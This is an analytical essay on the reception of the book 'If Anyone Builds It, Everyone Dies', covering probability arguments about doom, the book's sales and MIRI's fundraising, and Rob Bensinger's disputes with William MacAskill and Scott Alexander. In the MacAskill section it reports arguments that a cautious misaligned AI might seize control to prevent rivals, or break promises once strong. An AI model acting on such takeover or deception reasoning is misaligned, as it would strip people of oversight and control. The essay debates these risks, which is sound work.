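Friendly readers also had doubts. The blogger Scott Alexander had endorsed the book, but in his review he thought the Sable story suffered from starting with a sudden technical leap that the main argument does not need. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote a critical review, which MIRI's side answered at length. Zach Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, objected to presenting doom as settled. His complaint fits the book's wording, "will die" rather than "may die", although MIRI printed Shanahan's doubts on the book's website.

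### Five stages of doom

The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog tried to show with arithmetic that the authors were too confident. For everyone to die, several things must go wrong. Companies must build superintelligence, ordinary training must fail to align it, better methods must fail too, no near-disaster may frighten governments into stopping, and the AI must be able to kill everyone. The chance that all five happen is the product of the five chances:

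- at 90% each, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59, or 59%;
- at 80% each, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33, or 33%.

Someone can therefore be pessimistic about every stage and still be far from certain of doom. His own estimates were mostly much lower and combined to give about 2.6%.

Max Harms, a MIRI researcher who also writes science fiction, answered that this method is misleading because the stages depend on each other, and called it an example of what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People have to estimate each probability on the assumption that everything before it has already gone wrong, and they seldom adjust the later ones enough. For example, if both ordinary training and the better methods have failed, the problem is probably harder than most experts thought, which should raise the later probabilities. Few people also like to write 99% for anything, so splitting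 a story into more stages tends to make it look less likely.

Suppose, for example, that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each stage has a 99% chance of going wrong, and if it is easy, 61%. The average for each stage is still 80%, but the chance that all five go wrong is about 52% instead of 33%.

Harms is right that careless multiplication can give a figure that is much too low. But multiplying is valid if each estimate already accounts for the earlier failures, and then the two sides disagree only about the numbers. Bentham's Bulldog's first stage doesn't belong in a test of the book's thesis, since "if anyone builds it" takes that stage for granted. Without it, the totals rise to 66% and 41%, which are more than enough to justify alarm but fall short of the near-certainty in the title.

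### Sales and influence

Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book had reached number eight in nonfiction on Apple Books, and number two in Britain. The LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* reported that it then entered The New York Times lists dated 5 October, at number seven for combined print and e-book nonfiction and number eight for hardcover nonfiction. These ranks compare one week's sales with those of other books. MIRI had spent months collecting orders from people who mostly agreed with it already, so the strong first week partly reflects how many supporters it had.

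In its December newsletter, MIRI (2025) called the launch "a success". MIRI (2025) was more cautious in the appeal for its first fundraiser in six years. It reported millions of views for the authors' interviews, but acknowledged that journalists were often polarized and that it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence. Producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned. MIRI said its talks with policymakers had become more productive, and that several members of Congress, whom it did not name, had told it the book had influenced their thinking. This may have been politeness, and in June Soares had written that none of the members who praised the book in private would yet endorse it in public.

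Donors' response was mixed. MIRI asked for $6 million and raised $3.4 million, according to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). About $1.8 million came from roughly 350 donors and the rest from a matching grant. More than half of the donors were new, but they gave only 38% of the money. The book may not be the reason they gave, because MIRI had not held a fundraiser since 2019. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, gave $10 million. By March the communications team had grown from 5 people to 13, according to MIRI (2026).

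Later evidence is suggestive at best. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), which Bensinger co-signed in June, lists editions in seven other languages. It also mentions a survey taken before and after a talk by Soares at Harvard, but gives no figures, and people who choose to attend such a talk aren't typical. The most concrete evidence is that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson called for a treaty to ban superintelligence at the end of a public debate in which Soares was one of six panelists. In April, however, Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants international cooperation against the threat, said there had been "no serious discussion" of it in the Senate.

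Alarm about AI reached Congress that September, a year after the book was published. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, traced it to warnings from Anthropic insiders. Bensinger began a later post, "Meeting the moment", by declaring that the global conversation on AI had begun. He mentioned a resignation from Anthropic, calls for a slowdown from company heads and more than a thousand employees, and a series of incidents with rogue AI. The book may have made some politicians more willing to believe the industry insiders' warnings, but those warnings could have caused the same alarm without it.

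## How did Bensinger defend MIRI's message, and did his replies hold up?

Bensinger defended MIRI's message in two long public disputes, with William MacAskill in autumn 2025 and with Scott Alexander in April 2026. In both, his arguments held up better than his accounts of what other people believed.

MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, posted his review on Twitter in September 2025, soon after the book came out, and it drew more than 100,000 views. He praised Yudkowsky and Soares for saying plainly what they think, but found their arguments worse than he had expected. Bensinger replied on Twitter and copied the reply to LessWrong and the EA Forum. He thanked Max Harms and other MIRI staff for ideas and phrasings, but wrote that the reply mainly reflected his own views. A long section paraphrases a conversation with an unnamed MIRI colleague, in the colleague's voice.

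### MacAskill's objections

MacAskill thought evolution was a weak analogy for AI training because engineers have tools that evolution lacked, such as the ability to test a model in many different environments. Bensinger agreed about the tools, but said the book used evolution only to argue that the link between what a system is trained to do and what it ends up wanting is complicated and can break as the system gets smarter. He then made the argument without evolution, saying that training for success produces a mess of internal drives that balance out only under training conditions. He said current models already show such drives, and companies patch the symptoms without understanding the causes. He gave the example of a model whose safeguards fail as soon as users switch to Portuguese. His reply answers the charge that the case rests on an analogy. But the Portuguese example shows only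 that the safeguard training was shallow, not that a superintelligence would have lethal goals.

MacAskill's second objection was that imperfect alignment need not be catastrophic. Current models are imperfectly aligned and do little harm, and even a powerful AI with the wrong goals might be too averse to risk to attempt a takeover and might prefer to strike a deal with humans. Bensinger replied that AI systems find new options as they become more capable, so their goals have to produce good results in situations that nobody foresaw. He added that seizing control is sometimes the safer choice. If humans might build a second, more reckless AI, a cautious one has a reason to stop them. And an AI that kept its promises only because it was weak would have no reason to keep them once it was strong. These are good replies to anyone who relies on caution or deals for permanent safety. MacAskill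 later described deals more modestly, as a way to buy time.

The third objection, from MacAskill, was that the book skipped a crucial period of gradual progress between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. He thought people could use vast amounts of AI labour to work on alignment during this period, with each generation of AI helping to align the next. Bensinger doubted that progress would stay smooth for that long. He noted that Paul Christiano, who did most to popularize the idea of a soft takeoff, still gave a hard takeoff a 30% chance in 2018. In 2022 Christiano said he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics, which he later lost.

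Bensinger also argued that gradual progress would hardly help. He imagined a ruler who believes his general can never stage a coup, because the general gets only one new soldier a day. By testing the general while he is too weak to win, the ruler learns little about what he will do once he is strong enough. Even if the ruler could read the general's mind and stop him thinking about a coup, the change would have to last until a coup could succeed. This is the same argument as Yudkowsky's dragon analogy, and it has the same limit. Bensinger's other comparison, between driving off a 200-foot cliff and a 2,000-foot one, is worse because it assumes that both falls are fatal, which is what MacAskill disputed.

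In the same passage, Bensinger named the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, as a good guess for AI's next big milestone. A proof made with AI followed little more than a year later, in November 2026. The guess was impressive, but it doesn't settle the argument about takeoff, because Bensinger granted that steps of this size can add up to fairly smooth curves.

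The post says that if companies race ahead, the amount of alignment progress humans could make with help from AI that is not yet superhuman is "basically none". This comes from the paraphrased conversation, which mixes the two speakers' views, so it is at least partly the colleague's claim. The reasoning is that real progress needs a new understanding of intelligence, and that reaching one takes a great deal of intelligence. On this view, slightly superhuman AI would be stumped too, or would see that helping was not in its interest, or would be confidently wrong, or would visibly get nowhere. These four outcomes don't establish "basically none", because they leave out AI that solves parts of the problem in ways people can check. Such help may not amount to much, though, since checking is much harder in alignment than in mathematics.

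MacAskill called the proposed ban extremely unlikely and a distraction from more concrete measures. He said a badly designed ban could give trailing companies time to catch up, and that governments could instead ban only certain kinds of AI, such as systems trained on long tasks. Bensinger answered that calling a proposal unlikely can make it so, and that campaigning for compute monitoring takes little away from other safety work. He said people who would support a halt under certain conditions should say so loudly and name the conditions. Zvi, who doesn't endorse the book's full demand either, agreed that people who think a ban is necessary should ask for one, and thought MacAskill's partial bans would not work technically.

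MacAskill later gave an example of the downside. He had tried to persuade someone who could have doubled the money going to AI safety. This person took the danger seriously but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, and found that idea so foolish that the conversation made no progress. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's TIME article was a big factor. This is one anecdote, and the person may have had other reasons, but Bensinger had no comparable evidence that the distraction was small.

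### A one in ten chance of ruin

Bensinger's most effective argument did not require anyone to accept the book's pessimism. He listed five things that he thought MacAskill was assuming:

- alignment is easy enough for researchers to solve with the help of weaker AI;
- they will have enough time;
- the most careful companies will make no important mistake;
- the least careful companies will be competent too, or others will somehow stop them;
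- whoever ends up with superintelligence will use it well.

On his reading of MacAskill, the plan would fail if any one of these were false. He doubted that anyone could be more than 90% confident that all five were true. Even 90% confidence leaves a one-in-ten chance that at least one is false. He wrote that nobody would put their family on a plane with those odds unless they were desperate.

If the five assumptions were independent, someone would have to be about 98% sure of each to be 90% sure of all five, since 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90. This looks like the method Bentham's Bulldog used against the book, applied in reverse. Bensinger saw the resemblance and said he was judging the set as a whole, not multiplying guesses. The weaker step in his argument is that a false assumption would lead to disaster. If only half of such failures did, the risk would be 5%, which would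 still be high enough to ground any airline.

MacAskill replied that the book did not argue for a 10% chance of ruin, and that he had not argued against one. Bensinger had said that current alignment work was insufficient rather than irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be sure enough that it would remain insufficient, even with help from advanced AI and extra time, to conclude that only a worldwide moratorium would make a difference.

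Buck Shlegeris made a similar point. He told Bensinger that the weaker claims mattered most for decisions, but that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to centre the book on a much stronger one, so critics were entitled to answer it. He had praised the book in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, calling its first two parts the best available explanation of the basic danger for general readers, although its thesis did not persuade him.

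They were right about this. Bensinger's argument is a good reason to want the option of a halt, and perhaps a halt itself, but it can't support the claim that "everyone dies". He more or less accepted the distinction. He told Shlegeris that agreement on monitoring and on being able to slow down mattered "overwhelmingly" more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20–50% or higher. The book's title is therefore an odd choice of main message, unless Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to say what they believe, which is MIRI's stated rule.

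### What MacAskill really thought

The larger problem was that MacAskill did not hold most of the views Bensinger attributed to him. Bensinger had written that MacAskill was "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen" and that he opposed compute monitoring. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said this relied too heavily on a single paragraph. He thought MacAskill had meant to reject an immediate global ban with crude tools, and probably favoured monitoring and even pauses under certain conditions. Habryka himself disliked the review and thought it was dismissive of the book's proposals. Shlegeris called Bensinger's summary a "ridiculous straw man" and pointed to a sentence in which MacAskill described the risk of AI takeover as "enormously important".

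Bensinger said that the sentence had barely registered with him. He remembered MacAskill as having seemed mostly unconcerned about near-term catastrophes, so he thought that "enormously important" might have meant a chance of 1 in 10,000. He admitted that he had been overconfident, and said he should have set out the alternatives and asked MacAskill which one he accepted instead of building an interpretation and attacking it. He added an apology at the top of the post. But he maintained that MacAskill had been cagey, that most readers would have taken the review the same way, and that MacAskill could easily have prevented the misunderstanding. He said that one sentence about the value of being able to slow down would have made him feel "dramatically more positive".

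MacAskill then wrote that sentence. He conceded that he had worded his remark about governance poorly, and had some sympathy with the complaint that his tone did not match the danger. He thought the risk of AI takeover was high but not extremely high, perhaps between 1% and 40%, and had put his own estimate at 1–10%. He favoured "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many technical and political measures that each help a little, including ways to slow AI development once AI begins to improve itself. His best guess was that fully automated AI research would produce three to five years of progress in one year, and he gave a 10–20% chance to much faster progress. He also expected humanity to mismanage the future even if alignment went well, which is close to the opposite of Bensinger's fifth assumption.

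Bensinger was partly right. MacAskill said he went back and forth on whether faster AI development at present was good or bad, and currently leaned towards mildly good. He argued that society would wake up earlier and that a shortage of computing power would hold back the later, more dangerous acceleration. He wasn't calling for a race as fast as possible, but his position was much further from a halt than his defenders had suggested. One reader also asked how a collection of small measures could add up to decades of delay, or to an AI that doesn't kill everyone, but MacAskill had already said he would probably not respond further.

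### The 2026 dispute over candour

Bensinger made the same kind of mistake the following April, this time involving more people. Someone on Twitter had asked what bad things effective altruists had done about AI risk. He replied that they had supplied money and staff to two leading AI companies. He said they had also brought into the field the habits of choosing words strategically instead of saying what they thought, and of appealing to modesty selectively to dismiss views and plans they disliked.

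He attributed three positions to Dario Amodei and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people": worrying only about dangers that current data show, demanding proof from anyone who says alignment is too hard or that governments can coordinate, and playing down their fears to gain influence for later. The second is his most interesting charge. Engineers normally have to show that a bridge is safe, but he thought effective altruists were asking critics to prove that AI is dangerous, while also demanding strong evidence that treaties could work.

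Scott Alexander replied that this was untrue. Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy, had publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 50% and said he would probably pause AI development if everyone thought as he did. Amodei had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Alexander also blamed MIRI for introducing DeepMind to its funders and for getting Sam Altman and Elon Musk interested in AI, and suggested that MIRI might have benefited from being a little more strategic. He wanted people to try many desperate plans at once, and accused MIRI and a few allies of sabotaging every plan but their own.

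Shlegeris thought both men were badly confused. He said Karnofsky and others who had worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, such as Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, had thought about misaligned superintelligence in detail for years and had never pressed him to play down his concerns. He thought the first two positions reasonably described Anthropic's leaders but not these people, and he advised readers to place "very little trust" in Bensinger's claims about what others believe. That advice was harsh, but the MacAskill episode gave it some basis. Habryka partly disagreed with Shlegeris. He thought the description was exaggerated but fitted Anthropic's leaders and probably the current heads of Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

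Shlegeris also rejected the idea that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists, and Alexander withdrew it. Bensinger's profile carried a notice that his views are his own, but Alexander had assumed that if enough of MIRI's communications staff said something in a serious tone, it was in some sense an official message. Yudkowsky had told him it was not. Alexander narrowed his complaint to Bensinger, the campaign group PauseAI and perhaps Yudkowsky.

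Bensinger then clarified that he saw about a 55% chance that effective altruism's net effect on AI risk was positive. His post had begun as an answer to someone who asked why that figure was so low, and he said it was an error to post it separately without that context. He apologized for failing to distinguish between Amodei, Open Philanthropy and general habits, and for putting sarcastic criticism into his summaries of other people's views. He still called Open Philanthropy's bet on OpenAI a disaster and thought that a culture of caginess had damaged public discussion.

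Bensinger's case against Anthropic was much better than the original post. He argued that a few alarming quotations prove little, and that Anthropic should be judged by the average of what it tells the public, with more weight on the statements it displays most prominently. Amodei gave the 25% figure when an interviewer asked him for a number on stage, and Anthropic's website does not display it in a banner. Amodei had also spoken to lawmakers of the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks", although he expected very powerful AI within years. Bensinger quoted Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague, who thought that Amodei's essay "The Adolescence of Technology" gave a false impression that Anthropic had the problem under control. The test is fair, but Bensinger did not carry it out and instead chose his own examples, as Alexander had.

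On treaties, Bensinger agreed that he had been too glib in calling governments "incredibly trigger-happy" about bans, if anyone took this to mean that banning superintelligence would be easy. He denied that MIRI had sped up AI on balance, and said that in his 13 years there the fear of doing so had constrained everything he wrote. In 2024, however, he had said that alignment researchers as a group had mainly brought AGI closer. He may be right that MIRI was an exception, but the care he took over his writing is not evidence of its effects.

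### The case for quiet work

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, had already given a better answer to the charge of selective modesty than Alexander did. He wrote it while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI was still a draft, so no later than mid-2025. He said that since 2010 he had thought, going by his own reasoning alone, that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone, but that he was less sure once he took other people's opinions into account. He thought he and Yudkowsky differed mainly over how confident anyone can be about technology that nobody yet understands, and much less over what they dared to say in public. Bensinger could call this deference a mistake, but it's hard to call it spin, because Muehlhauser published both the view he reached on his own and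 the less certain one.

Muehlhauser wanted people who agree with the book's title to argue for it loudly, because he saw a lack of political will as the greatest obstacle. But he thought most concrete progress had come from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. His examples were the network of government AI safety institutes, the European code, the companies' own safety policies, export controls on chips and some technical research. He acknowledged that earlier writing about AI risk had influenced many of these people, so his examples don't separate quiet work from public argument as clearly as he suggested.

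Some of these gains have also been weakened. Bensinger complained that Anthropic had since dropped core commitments from its safety policy, and the American government has loosened its export controls. Still, Muehlhauser could point to existing institutions and rules, which nobody calling for a halt could yet do.

An adviser who briefs European policymakers thought the argument about tone missed the main problem. By the adviser's rough count, about 2% of the relevant officials had heard enough about the danger to have an opinion, another 10% had heard something, mostly from people who dismissed it, and the rest had never discussed it. The count covers one person's contacts, but if it is roughly right, too few European officials have heard from either blunt or careful advocates for anyone to tell which approach works better there.
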